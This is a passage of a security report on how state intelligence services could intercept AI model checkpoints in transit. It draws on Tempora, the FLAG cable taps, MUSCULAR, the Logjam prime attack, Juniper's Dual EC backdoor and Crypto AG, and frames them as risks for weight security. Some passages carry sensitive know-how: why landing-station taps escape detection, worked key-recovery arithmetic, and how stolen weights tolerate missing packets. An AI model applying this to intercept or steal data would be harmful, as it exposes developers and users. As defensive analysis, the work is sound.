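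Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), which oversees the intelligence agencies, defended the system as selective. GCHQ chose a small share of the internet's "bearers" (its word for channels on a fibre), collected a fraction of the traffic on those, and showed analysts only the items that further searches picked out. Just Security, a US law journal, quoted the committee's total of 100,000 bearers. These limits protect the public much better than they protect an AI developer sending a checkpoint, because by the committee's account GCHQ decides which channels to collect from and could choose the developer's.

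Parliament kept bulk interception in a new law, the Investigatory Powers Act, in 2016. By then just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on data from bulk warrants. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that the bulk interception regime under the older law had violated the right to privacy.

### The FLAG cables

GCHQ's partners were companies that had access to a cable but did not necessarily own it. The two FLAG (Fibre-optic Link Around the Globe) cables belonged to an Indian company, Reliance Globalcom. One runs 28,000 kilometres from Cornwall to Japan by way of Egypt, the Arabian Peninsula and India. The other, FLAG Atlantic 1, lands a few miles from the first. They meet in a building at Skewjack Farm, where Cable & Wireless connected them. Channel 4 News reported that Cable & Wireless also rented space on the cable to Japan.

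GCHQ copied the traffic at that junction, under the codename Nigella, and Cable & Wireless carried the selected part to GCHQ's station at Bude, further up the coast. Reliance was not a partner, and Obermaier and colleagues report that GCHQ instead hacked into the FLAG network, where it could see performance statistics and collect router-monitoring pages every week. This information would help an eavesdropper decide which channels to copy, so someone with access to a carrier's monitoring systems can learn something about a developer's traffic even if the developer encrypts it well.

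The Register reported that GCHQ had to hide the taps from the cables' owners, which would explain why it needed to hack their network. It is unclear whether Reliance knew about the taps. Channel 4 News could not find out if the government had served it with a warrant, and the company did not answer reporters' questions. Vodafone denied knowledge of the operation. Some published figures are also unreliable. Channel 4 News gave GCHQ's planned intake as "a trillion gigabytes of data per second", but the Asian cable was carrying only about 130 gigabits per second in 2011. The broad account, however, rests on GCHQ's own documents. Open Rights Group reports that the NSA got about 10% of its total collection through this operation.

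A developer that leases a dedicated link from a trusted cable owner would be in the same position as a FLAG customer, because the owner's honesty does not protect the traffic if another company runs the landing station or the backhaul. Open Rights Group adds that some equipment on these cables could insert data as well as copy it, so interference with the key exchange is also a practical risk.

### Oman and Denmark

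Tempora also had a site abroad. In June 2014 The Register described a GCHQ station at Seeb, on the north coast of Oman, with access to nine submarine cables passing through the Gulf and into the Red Sea. It was one of three in the country. Schneier (2014), in *GCHQ Intercept Sites in Oman*, noted that The Register had published no supporting document, though he thought the story accurate. GCHQ's leaked page partly fits the story, because it lists an "OPC" among the processing centres, and The Register gave Seeb's internal name as Overseas Processing Centre 1.

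The same page casts doubt on The Register's report that GCHQ copied everything on the nine cables into its buffers. In May 2012 the centre could process seven links of 10 gigabits per second each, about half of what the FLAG cable to Asia alone was carrying a year earlier. GCHQ presumably had access to all nine cables but buffered only part of their traffic.

Oman's government had helped build the station, originally to listen to satellites. It had close ties to Britain, which had supported the 1970 coup that brought Sultan Qaboos to power. He ruled until 2020. GCHQ reportedly got access to the cables through secret agreements with BT and Cable & Wireless. No public evidence shows whether Omani officials knew which cables GCHQ was copying or received any of the intelligence. Oman at least allowed a foreign service to run an interception station on its territory, which exposed the traffic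 of people and companies with no connection to the country. This is relevant again because developers are building AI campuses in the Gulf.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service worked with the NSA to intercept traffic on cables that pass through Denmark. After the Snowden leaks, the service began an internal inquiry, Operation Dunhammer, into how the NSA had used this access. The inquiry concluded in 2015 that the NSA had spied on senior politicians in neighbouring countries between 2012 and 2014, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and her foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. The NSA had searched the intercepted traffic with XKeyscore, which Tempora also used.

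The cooperation continued after the inquiry. In 2020, after a new defence minister learned of the matter, the head of the service and three other officials were suspended. The inquiry's findings did not become public until May 2021, when the Danish broadcaster DR and its partners reported them. The case is awkward for route planners because Denmark was friendly with all the countries involved. A German developer sending weights to a site in Norway would probably have considered a Danish landing safe, although a third country's intelligence service had access to it.

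### Sea and shore compared

| | Device on the seabed | Copy made ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | a specially equipped submarine and divers for every visit | payments to carriers, such as GCHQ's £20.3 million budget for Cable & Wireless in 2010 |
| Capacity | whatever the device can store between visits | 592 channels within GCHQ's reach in 2010, about a tenth sent home |
| Delay | a month or more | minutes |
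| Secrecy | only the agencies and crews need to know | carrier staff know, and often officials of the host state |
| Cooperation | none from the cable's owner or the landing states | a company with equipment on the route, and a state that permits or orders it |

The NSA paid its cooperating telecoms companies a total of $278 million in 2013, whereas a single modern attack submarine costs billions. A state that can give orders to a landing station therefore has little reason to tap the cable at sea. Sea taps make sense when both ends of a cable lie in countries that would refuse to help, as in the Sea of Okhotsk. A developer sending weights between two friendly countries should mostly think about sea taps by Russia, China or the United States. If the cable lands in a hostile state, the developer should assume that the state will intercept the data at the landing station.

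Tapping cables on land looks hard to keep secret because so many people have to keep quiet. However, the known cases show no clear difference in secrecy between land and sea taps. Pelton revealed the sea tap and Snowden the land taps, and both had worked for the eavesdroppers. The cable's owner did not discover the copying in either case. The public can count only the operations that somebody exposed, so the real proportions could be different.

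### Whether the buffer could hold a checkpoint

GCHQ built Tempora to sift emails and web pages, which are far smaller than a checkpoint, but it would have had ample storage for one. Forty-six links of 10 gigabits per second carry about 5,000 TB a day at full speed, or 15,000 TB over three days. GCHQ's page could mean either that the filter kept 30% of the traffic or that it removed 30%. If it kept 30%, the buffers held about 4,500 TB. A 2 TB set of weights would have taken up less than 0.05% of that, and a 12 TB training checkpoint about 0.27%.

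The filter would have been a bigger obstacle. Large file transfers were among the first traffic GCHQ discarded, so if its analysts had never heard of the developer, it would probably have discarded the checkpoint along with film downloads. But the same page lists VPN traffic among the categories to keep, and mentions rules that promoted traffic by IP subnet, a block of neighbouring internet addresses. GCHQ might therefore have kept a checkpoint sent through a VPN between two data centres. If it had known the addresses of one site, a single subnet rule would have been enough to keep the checkpoint.

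Link speeds have changed more than storage. Tempora's equipment handled links of 10 gigabits per second, and one modern wavelength of 400 gigabits per second would have used 87% of the combined capacity of all 46 links. GCHQ was already working on links of 100 gigabits per second at the time, and nobody outside the agencies knows what it can process now. Older figures suggest that these limits change quickly. In 2008 some NSA sites received more than 20 TB a day and could hold it for as little as 24 hours, so one 12 TB checkpoint would have filled over half of the store. By 2012 the same checkpoint would have taken up very little of the available storage.

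Moving the copy from the landing station to the agency would not have been hard either. GCHQ had two channels of 10 gigabits per second between Skewjack and Bude, which together could have carried 2 TB in 13 minutes and 12 TB in 80, although other intelligence would have had to wait. Analysts could also move selected material into long-term storage, so a three-day buffer would have given GCHQ three days to notice a valuable transfer and save the file indefinitely. If the developer had encrypted the file properly, GCHQ could still have stored it but would not have been able to read it.

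### Ships over the cables in 2026

Reports of ships loitering over cables became frequent in 2026, and most of the officials and journalists involved suspect sabotage rather than tapping. In April the British government disclosed that Russia had used specialised submarines to survey cables and pipelines, possibly to prepare for sabotage. The submarines belong to GUGI, the deep-sea research directorate of the Russian defence ministry. *Russian vessels mapping UK undersea cables* (Langford, 2026) summarises a US Congressional Research Service report, which describes GUGI's main work as reconnaissance and intelligence collection and adds that it may be able to cut cables.

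In October *The Telegraph* published an analysis of more than 500 incidents since 2021 in which Russian trawlers had lingered over cables around Britain or followed their routes. Its reporters compared satellite tracks with nautical charts and identified 17 vessels. Tom's Hardware's *17 Russian trawlers logged mapping undersea cables connecting the US and Europe* explains that public charts give only a cable's general position, while any operation on the cable needs a more exact one. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Trawlers Go Fishing for Cables* (2026), the newspaper judged that underwater drones could later cut the cables or put sleeves around them to interrupt the data. In that account the sleeves are meant to stop traffic, although they sound like the Ivy Bells device. The same article reports that American, British and Norwegian forces disrupted a Russian trial of a cable-sabotage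 robot near Svalbard in March.

Two old Russian tugs, *Ajax* and *Sarmat*, circled over the power and data cables of the Danish island of Læsø for five days in late September, and the municipality feared damage. Staalesen (2026), in *Russian tugs sail suspiciously over underwater infrastructure*, cites a report that *Sarmat* was towing a barge with an excavator, which could work on the seabed. The tugs then went on towards Norway, where *Sarmat* entered the area around a gas pipeline three times in a day, and nobody has established what they were doing.

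In September, a Chinese research ship near a cable off the northern Philippines ignored radio calls and broadcast a false identity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese survey ship loitering near undersea cable ignores Philippine demands to withdraw* treats this as suspected mapping and notes that there are no confirmed reports of Chinese attacks on cables.

Together, the 2026 reports are good evidence that Russia, at least, is mapping cables, and they give reasonable grounds to fear sabotage. None contains evidence of a tap. They cannot rule one out, because a tap would also require mapping first, but a trawler that follows nine cables across the Atlantic is surveying far more seabed than anyone would need to copy one company's traffic.

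Sabotage could still make interception easier by pushing traffic onto a backup route through a hostile country. No report suggests that anyone has cut a cable for this purpose. A developer can decide in advance which backup routes its weights may use, and stop the transfer if none of them is available.

### What operators can detect

Cable operators can detect a disturbance by monitoring a cable's voltage and light levels. Landing stations feed its amplifiers a constant electric current, and the voltage changes if seawater reaches the conductor. A bend or a new splice reduces the light arriving at the receiver. To locate the disturbance, operators send a pulse of light down the fibre and time the faint reflections. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reflection that returns after 5 milliseconds comes from a point 500 kilometres away. Some operators now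 also use the fibre to sense vibration, which can reveal an anchor or a vehicle on the seabed, usually only on the stretch nearest the shore.

These methods would make a tap at sea risky to install. An operator who saw a short interruption far from land would still have trouble identifying the cause, because fishing gear and anchors cause most cable faults. The eavesdropper might also install the tap while the cable was already out of service, and if the tap drew off very little light, the loss could be mistaken for ordinary ageing.

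The same measurements reveal almost nothing about a tap in a landing station. The operator, or a company working for it, connects the splitter during normal maintenance, so later tests compare the line with a baseline that already includes it. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light weakens the signal by about half a decibel, which station equipment can easily make up. If the company copies the data after its equipment has turned the light back into electrical signals, there is no optical loss. The amplifiers on the seabed behave as before because nobody has touched the cable.

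The developer sees even less than the operator. Its routers at either end show the same speed, delay and error rate whether or not the traffic is being copied. Even if it rents a whole fibre, it gets at most the right to test that fibre between its own two ends. It could ask the carrier, but the carrier may not be allowed to answer. When Channel 4 News asked Vodafone about Nigella, the company replied that it had processes for complying with warrants "which we're not allowed to talk about".

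## The tapping of Google's and Yahoo's private links

The cables that GCHQ tapped in Cornwall carried traffic for many companies. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that GCHQ and the NSA had also tapped Google's and Yahoo's private links, in a project codenamed MUSCULAR. This is the closest known precedent for intercepting AI checkpoints because the two companies, like an AI developer with sites in several countries, were copying very large amounts of data between their own data centres over fibre that no other customer used.

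### How the tap worked

Google and Yahoo had data centres on four continents and kept copies of users' data at several of them, to guard against losing a site and to keep their services fast. Account data therefore moved between sites constantly. According to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, each company had bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for its exclusive use. Insiders said the companies had reason to believe these networks were safe.

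An email to a Google user was encrypted between the user's computer and Google with SSL, which also protects web pages. Google's front-end servers, which face the public internet, removed the SSL and passed the email on in readable form, even over the fibre to other data centres. An NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" included a hand-drawn sketch of this arrangement, with a note beside the front-end servers that encryption was "added and removed here!" and a smiley face. EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the companies had probably left the links unencrypted because they considered them secure. It also inferred that the NSA found SSL hard to remove, since the agency preferred to collect data where Google had already removed it.

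The two agencies copied everything on the links they tapped. GCHQ put the traffic into a buffer similar to Tempora's, which held three to five days' worth. Custom software unpacked the companies' internal data formats, and filters then selected what the NSA wanted. One filter was meant to discard the web pages that Google's crawler had gathered for its search engine. The Register's *NSA, UK hacked Yahoo! and Google data center interconnects* explains that the NSA could search the buffer with up to 100,000 terms. That was more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, the court-approved programme through which it already obtained data directly from Google and Yahoo.

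In the 30 days to 8 January 2013, field staff sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, about six million a day. Some were metadata, and others contained text, audio or video. The count is a poor guide to the volume of data, since a record may show only who emailed whom. The tap was small by the agencies' standards. The tap on the FLAG cables produced about 14.1 billion records in the same period, nearly 80 times as many.

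The NSA's access point, which it called DS-200B, was in Britain. The NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner, and the court that supervises surveillance in the United States had no jurisdiction there. In 2011 a judge of that court had ruled that a much smaller collection from cables on American soil was illegal. An American company's data therefore lost some legal protection against its own government when it left the country.

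The tap ran for at least 17 months. *Content Acquisition Optimization*, a set of internal NSA slides, describes collection at DS-200B in September 2011, and collection there was still under way in February 2013. Google said it had not been aware of any interception.

### Documents, inferences and denials

The documents are strong evidence that the agencies were reading internal traffic. The NSA had to write software for a proprietary format that Yahoo used to move whole email accounts, and the agency was unlikely to encounter that format on the public internet.

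The evidence about which carrier gave access is weaker. IT Pro's *NSA intercepts data from Google and Yahoo servers* describes an unnamed telecoms provider that gave the agencies access to cables or switches. The New York Times reported that Level 3, a large network company, apparently supplied the cables between Google's data centres. According to Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link That Gave The Feds A Way* (2013), Level 3 told the newspaper: "We comply with the laws in each country where we operate." *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also named Level 3 among seven companies it linked to Tempora. That makes Level 3 a plausible candidate, but even if it helped GCHQ with some cables, that would not prove it helped with these.

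Perlroth and Markoff report in *NSA may have tapped data on cables* that people familiar with Google's and Yahoo's networks suspected the fibre itself had been tapped, which they inferred from how the networks were built. The fibre belonged to companies such as Verizon, BT, Vodafone and Level 3.

An agency can also use a carrier's equipment without the carrier's consent, as GCHQ did when it hacked the FLAG network. *New details from the Snowden files found by the Libroot collective* (2026) summarises the work of an anonymous group that is rereading the leaked documents. In an NSA presentation about a tool for mapping the internet, the group found some 20 more large telecoms providers whose networks the agencies appeared to have compromised. A developer therefore has to worry about the security of its carrier's equipment as well as the honesty of the carrier's managers.

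Officials denied something different from what the Post had reported. In *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers*, Baldor (2013) reports that when an interviewer asked the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, whether the agency had infiltrated the companies' databases, he replied, "Not to my knowledge," and added that the NSA was not authorised to take data from a US company's servers. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo*, the leaked documents describe collection from the lines between data centres and do not mention access to the data centres. Yahoo's statement also left out the lines, saying only that the company had given no agency access to its data centres.

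Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, was outraged that the government seemed to have intercepted data "from our private fiber networks". In a press release the next day, the NSA (2013) said that recent articles had "misstated facts", but did not identify any errors. It said that it collected the communications of foreign targets "irrespective of the provider that carries them", and a spokeswoman denied that it gathered vast quantities of Americans' data in this way. The agency did not deny tapping the links in either statement. GCHQ declined to comment.

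### The Yahoo mailboxes

In July 2012 Yahoo began transferring entire email accounts in a format called Narchive. The NSA did not know why, but guessed that users had moved or that Yahoo was backing up overseas data in the United States. Each transfer could include years of messages and attachments.

According to speaker's notes for an internal briefing, NSA (2013), the mailboxes in this migration were using 15 GB of the 60 GB allowed each day for content from DS-200B in PINWALE, the agency's long-term store. Analysts complained that old email was diluting their work. Staff expected the figure to double after an upgrade that summer. The notes describe a milder problem than later accounts, which often say the migration overwhelmed the NSA's main database.

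The staff checked about 10,000 of the messages and found that 59% were more than six months old when collected, so they proposed to stop sending the older messages to PINWALE, which would free about 8.9 GB a day. The messages would still be available in the site's own store, and the NSA would go on extracting their metadata. The staff also pointed out that the agency could get the same email on demand through a legal order.

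An earlier surge at DS-200B was more disruptive. In September 2011 a hacker took over the Yahoo account of an Iranian whom the NSA was monitoring and used it to send spam. The account's contacts included groups with hundreds or thousands of members. The NSA collected the spam, recipients' inboxes each time they opened them, and the address books of people who had added the account. A Washington Post article republished by The Pulitzer Prizes reports that after nine days the NSA had to stop collecting on the account and several of its contacts. The slides estimate that keeping only targets' inboxes and address books would have cut the volume entering PINWALE by more than 90%, although the site would still have buffered the rest.

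In both cases, the NSA could copy far more than it wanted to keep, so it held everything near the tap for a few days and was strict about what it stored permanently.

### Why a checkpoint is different

A checkpoint would have far exceeded DS-200B's allowance of 60 GB a day. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 TB, which equals 33 days of the allowance, and a 12 TB training checkpoint equals 200 days. But the allowance was an administrative limit, which managers could have raised for a valuable file. A single link of 10 gigabits per second can carry a day's allowance in 48 seconds.

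As with Tempora, recognising the file would have been harder than storing it. The NSA searched for things like email addresses and phone numbers. To find a file of weights, which is almost entirely numbers, it would have had to know the sites' addresses or the file format. An unpublished format would give little protection, because the NSA learned to unpack Yahoo's. The NSA could not predict when Yahoo would move an account, but checkpoint transfers would be easier to anticipate because developers save checkpoints at regular intervals.

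The interceptor also needs nearly all of the checkpoint file, because a model's weights work only together. Splitting a checkpoint across several cables may therefore help protect it. By contrast, an analyst can read one email without the rest of the mailbox, so the NSA could plan to discard more than half of Yahoo's messages without losing much.

Small gaps are much less serious. A passive tap cannot ask the sender to repeat a packet it missed, and a 2 TB file takes about 1.4 billion packets of ordinary size. If the tap misses one packet in 10,000, it loses about 137,000 packets of some 730 weights each, or about 100 million weights out of a trillion. The interceptor could set the missing weights to zero, or approximate them from the next checkpoint, and the model would probably still work. Losses would do more damage if the developer had compressed the file before sending it, because one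 missing packet can make a whole compressed block unreadable.

### The companies' response

Google had started to encrypt its links before the Post's report appeared. In September 2013 Eric Grosse, its vice president for security engineering, said the company was hurrying to finish the work and called the situation "an arms race". Drummond later said that Google had been extending encryption to more of its links, especially those on the NSA's slide.

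Yahoo had announced no plan to encrypt these links when the Post published its report. In November, Data Center Knowledge's *Yahoo Will Encrypt All Data Moving Between its Data Centers* reported that its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had promised to do so. The work was complete by the following spring, according to SecurityWeek's *Yahoo Says Now Encrypting Traffic Between Datacenters, More Encryption Coming*. Since it took less than half a year, Yahoo could evidently have done it before the leak, which supports EFF's view that the companies had trusted the links.

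Microsoft made a similar promise, although it had no direct evidence that any government had breached its customers' data. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Microsoft's general counsel, Smith (2013), committed the company to encrypting customer content between data centres across its main services by the end of 2014. Smith wrote that government snooping was potentially an "advanced persistent threat", a term security specialists usually apply to skilled hackers working for states. Microsoft also promised perfect forward secrecy, in which the two ends agree on a temporary key for each session and then discard it. Someone who later steals a server's long-term key therefore cannot use it to decrypt recorded traffic from earlier sessions.

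### What the cloud companies encrypt now

Many AI developers rent their data centres from cloud companies, so those companies' default settings determine what a tap on their links would collect. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it encrypts all traffic between its regions (groups of nearby data centres) before the traffic leaves its secure facilities (AWS, 2025). This encryption happens at the physical layer, where the equipment on the line scrambles everything that crosses it. Traffic between customers' private networks in different regions gets a second layer of encryption, using AES-256, if it goes through one of three AWS connection services. AWS negotiates and manages the keys for this second layer.

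Google's approach depends on what it calls a physical boundary, the edge of a space controlled by Google or on its behalf. Google (2017) described how its internal services automatically encrypt their messages with 128-bit keys whenever traffic crosses that boundary. The system, ALTS, works at the application layer, so the program sending a message encrypts it. Google's *Encryption in transit*, the current description, also lists TLS, the successor to SSL, and PSP, which encrypts packets. In a 2024 edition of the same paper, Google said that data may still travel unencrypted inside a building and acknowledged that it cannot guard fibre links as it guards buildings. Before MUSCULAR became public, Google had in effect treated its whole private network as one protected building.

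Microsoft encrypts Azure traffic between data centres by default with MACsec, a standard under which the network devices at each end of a link encrypt everything sent between them.

| | Encrypted by default between regions | Layer | Who manages the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | all traffic, with a second layer for some connections between private networks | physical, then virtual network | AWS |
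| Google Cloud | traffic that leaves a physical boundary | application (ALTS) and packet (PSP) | Google |
| Azure | all traffic between data centres | data link (MACsec) | Microsoft |

An interceptor who repeated MUSCULAR on these links could not read the data unless the encryption equipment had a flaw or the interceptor had stolen the keys. The default encryption gives less protection against a government with legal power over the cloud company, because the company holds the keys and can decrypt the traffic if a court or ministry orders it to. The NSA had a legal route to Google's data through PRISM, in addition to its secret one. A developer can reduce this risk with end-to-end encryption under a key that the cloud company does not hold, although the server that decrypts the file may still belong to that company.

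Encryption at the physical or data-link layer also protects data on only one line at a time, so the data may be readable at a network site in a third country where two lines meet. A customer normally cannot see where this happens. The second AWS layer and Google's ALTS avoid this because they keep the data encrypted while equipment along the route forwards it.

The largest gap is in connections between Google's network and customers' own data centres, which Google's current paper does not cover. A developer who trains a model in Google Cloud and copies it to a foreign partner's campus has to arrange the encryption for that connection. Google suggests IPsec, which encrypts traffic between two networks, as one of several optional additions.

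### What a dedicated link protects against

A dedicated link keeps weights off the public internet, where networks choose routes using information from one another and an attacker can divert traffic by announcing false routes. It also prevents other customers from slowing a transfer, and the developer knows which companies handle the data and can negotiate contracts with them. These benefits help against criminals and opportunists.

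None of them stops a carrier or its government from copying the signal, and a dedicated link makes useful traffic easier for an interceptor to find. On ordinary cables, GCHQ had to pick it out from large volumes of film downloads. Google's private fibre carried only Google's traffic, and the main nuisance was data from its web crawler. A link between two AI sites might carry little except checkpoints and training updates, and the carrier's records would show which customer was leasing it.

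The type of lease affects how a carrier could copy the traffic. A developer that leases a whole fibre can install its own optical equipment at both ends, so the carrier would have to split the light to copy anything. With a leased wavelength, the carrier usually runs that equipment and can copy the data in electrical form, which causes no optical loss. Under either lease, the developer needs to encrypt the traffic before it reaches the carrier.

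## Encrypted links that were read anyway

Encrypting traffic before it reaches the carrier helps only if the encryption works, and intelligence services have read traffic that its senders thought was safe. The NSA decrypted VPN connections, unknown intruders altered the random-number generator in Juniper's firewalls, and the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a leading maker of cipher machines.

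### One prime for most VPN servers

Documents that Snowden leaked describe an NSA system for decrypting VPN traffic through passive eavesdropping, but they do not explain how the NSA found the keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019; first published in 2015) proposes a likely answer, which concerns the prime number that the two ends use in the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

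In the opening section's example, each site raised 5 to a secret power, divided by the prime 23 and sent the remainder. Virginia sent 8 and Spain sent 19. An attacker can do most of the computation before either site sends anything, by working out which powers of 5 leave the small remainders 2, 3 and 7. These are the 2nd, 16th and 19th powers. Virginia's 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, so its secret power is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6. Spain's 19 has no small factors, but adding 23 gives 42, which is 2 × 3 × 7. The corresponding powers, 2, 16 and 19, add up to 37. The remainders repeat every 22 powers, so Spain's secret power is 37 − 22, or 15.

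The same three powers would help against every later exchange that used 23 and 5. The number field sieve, the best published method for large primes, uses the same idea. Its first three stages build a very large table of powers and depend only on the prime. The last stage, called the descent, uses the table to find the secret behind one connection.

Adrian and colleagues carried out the attack on 512-bit primes, which some web software still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s. Preparation took a week for each prime, and breaking each connection then took a median of 70 seconds. They also discovered Logjam, a flaw that lets someone who can alter traffic force a web connection to use a 512-bit prime if the server still accepts one. A developer who controls both ends of a link can prevent this by refusing short primes.

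The researchers could only estimate the cost of attacking 1024-bit primes, a common size at the time. In 2015 they put the hardware at hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2019 they thought about $13 million of specialised chips could compute the table needed for one prime in a year, though they warned that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. The table could then be used against every connection that relied on that prime. RAND allows $10 million, slightly less than the 2019 estimate, for a standard operation by a leading state service.

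In May 2015, Adrian and colleagues scanned a random 1% of public internet addresses for servers using IKE (Internet Key Exchange), the protocol IPsec VPNs use to agree on keys. The same 1024-bit prime, from a standard list published in 1998, was chosen by 66.1% of servers using the first version of IKE and 63.9% of those using the second. A one-time computation for that prime would therefore have let anyone who could tap these servers' traffic decrypt it for about two-thirds of them.

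Adrian and colleagues estimate that each connection would then take about 30 core-days to break, or 43 minutes on 1,000 processor cores. Changing keys often would have helped little. If two AI sites used this prime and agreed on a new key every hour, an eavesdropper would need only 720 cores to keep up with all 24 exchanges a day.

The NSA's documents fit this explanation well. The agency's system needed both sides of the IKE exchange and any pre-shared key, a password that administrators set at both ends and that the older version of IKE mixes into the key calculation. Someone who could solve Diffie–Hellman for common primes would need exactly these inputs. The system sent the exchange to high-performance computers, looked up known pre-shared keys in a database called CORALREEF, and returned the key for the traffic. A tap that copied only one direction would miss one side of the exchange,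 so an eavesdropper might need a second tap if the return traffic took another cable.

However, the NSA could have found some keys in other ways. One document mentions a router implant that let the agency decrypt VPN traffic without seeing the key exchange. Adrian and colleagues think the main system covered too many different VPNs for implants to explain it, but they call their case suggestive rather than conclusive. In their account, the key exchange failed because it used a prime that was both short and shared. They recommend longer primes or a move to elliptic curves, which use different mathematics for the same exchange. By the formula they used for their estimates, a 2048-bit prime takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1024-bit one.

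### Juniper's predictable random numbers

Even with a long prime, each end has to choose its secret power at random. Computers usually do this with a random-number generator, which keeps a secret number, called its state, and calculates each output from it. Anyone who learns the state can calculate everything the generator will produce next.

Dual EC is a random number generator that the US standards agency, NIST, adopted after the NSA championed it. It uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A version with ordinary powers works the same way. Take the prime 23 again, with Q = 5 and P = 10, and suppose the state is 15. The generator outputs the remainder when 5 to the 15th power is divided by 23, which is 19. It then replaces its state with the remainder of 10 to the 15th power, which is 5, so the next output is the remainder of 5 to the 5th power, which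 is 20.

A listener who sees 19 should not be able to predict the next output, 20. But whoever chose the constants may know that 5 cubed leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That person can cube 19, divide by 23, and take the remainder, 5, which is the generator's new state. They can then predict every number that follows. This works because cubing an output built from Q gives the same result as building it from P. With numbers of realistic size, other people would have to solve a problem as hard as Diffie–Hellman to find the secret 3.

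Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, made the weakness public in 2007. Dual EC drops 16 bits of each output, but a listener can try all 65,536 possible values and check them against the next output.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies also used for VPNs. One change let outsiders log in as administrators. The other could let "a knowledgeable attacker who can monitor VPN traffic" decrypt it, according to an advisory quoted in a slide presentation by Green. Researchers compared the patched software with older versions to find the cause. The trade publication CIO reported that Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, a German security consultant, had identified the altered number as Q. The altered Q first appeared in version 6.3.0r12, and Juniper's patch restored the earlier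 value.

ScreenOS relied on Dual EC before the intruders altered it, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015). Juniper added the generator in 2008 with its own value of Q. In 2013 it told customers that this was safe because a second generator processed the output before anything used it.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that a programming error made ScreenOS skip the second generator and send out raw Dual EC output. The same 2008 release had also lengthened the nonce, a random number that each end sends unencrypted at the start of an IKE exchange, from 20 bytes to 32. Dual EC produces 30 bytes at a time, so a single nonce gave a listener one whole output and two more bytes for checking guesses. ScreenOS often generated the nonce before the secret power for Diffie–Hellman,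 so a listener who knew the secret behind Q could run the generator forward from the nonce to that power and calculate the key.

In a test, Checkoway and colleagues replaced the Dual EC constant Q in a real NetScreen device with their own value and passively decrypted a VPN session using only that session's traffic. A long prime would not have helped, because the attack did not rely on a weak prime.

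Researchers could not establish who changed Q or whose traffic that person read, but the change has no obvious purpose other than eavesdropping. Nobody has published a full account of how the intruders got into Juniper's code. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, and that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the US Defense Department, a major customer, wanted it. If so, a foreign service took over a weakness that an American agency had promoted. The intruders had to replace only a few constants. Customers who tested the output would have noticed nothing, because the numbers look equally random whichever Q is used.

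### The constants behind the NIST curves

Dual EC made people suspicious of other constants from the NSA, especially those behind the NIST elliptic curves, a standard set published in 2000 and widely used for key exchange and digital signatures. NIST had derived each curve by hashing a number called a seed, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. People feared that the NSA had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness that only it knew about. Schneier (2023) points out in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that these seeds are unrelated to the constants in Dual EC.

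Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee, was said to have made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but no one could reconstruct the phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random-number generator that had started from the time on the computer's clock. Anthropic staff found this in October with the company's AI model, Claude.

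Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that reproduces the seeds. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd number it tried.

This finding sharply limits how many curves the NSA could have tried. In 2017, two cryptographers described a way to hide a weakness by searching through 2⁷⁰ seeds, about a thousand billion billion. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each second produced, it would have had about a billion choices, roughly a trillion times fewer. Twenty-five years of public research would probably have uncovered a weakness common enough to turn up in a billion attempts.

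About half of the seeds that pass the known tests do not appear in the standard, and Valsorda could not work out why. The cause may be a bug in the software of the time, and the allowance of 16 curves was meant to cover it. The discovery concerns only how the curves were made. They are still vulnerable to a large quantum computer, or to a firewall that generates its secret numbers badly.

### Crypto AG

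Crypto AG sold cipher machines, and its owners wanted some of them to be breakable. Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer who had grown rich from a cipher machine for the US Army, opened the firm in Switzerland in 1952. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, American codebreakers could read the traffic of most countries at the time because so many used Hagelin's equipment, and they feared that his next model would end this. William Friedman, the US government's leading cryptologist, negotiated an unwritten agreement with Hagelin. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, it let the NSA decide which countries got breakable machines.

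In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each bought half of the company. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that their representatives signed the agreement in Munich. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA became the sole owner. Journalists from Germany, the United States and Switzerland revealed the arrangement in February 2020, after obtaining an internal CIA history.

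GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although the history gets some details about Switzerland wrong. It also found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. The Swiss service collected technical details so that it could break the devices itself, and later did so with American consent. Successive defence ministers knew nothing about it. The federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned the company.

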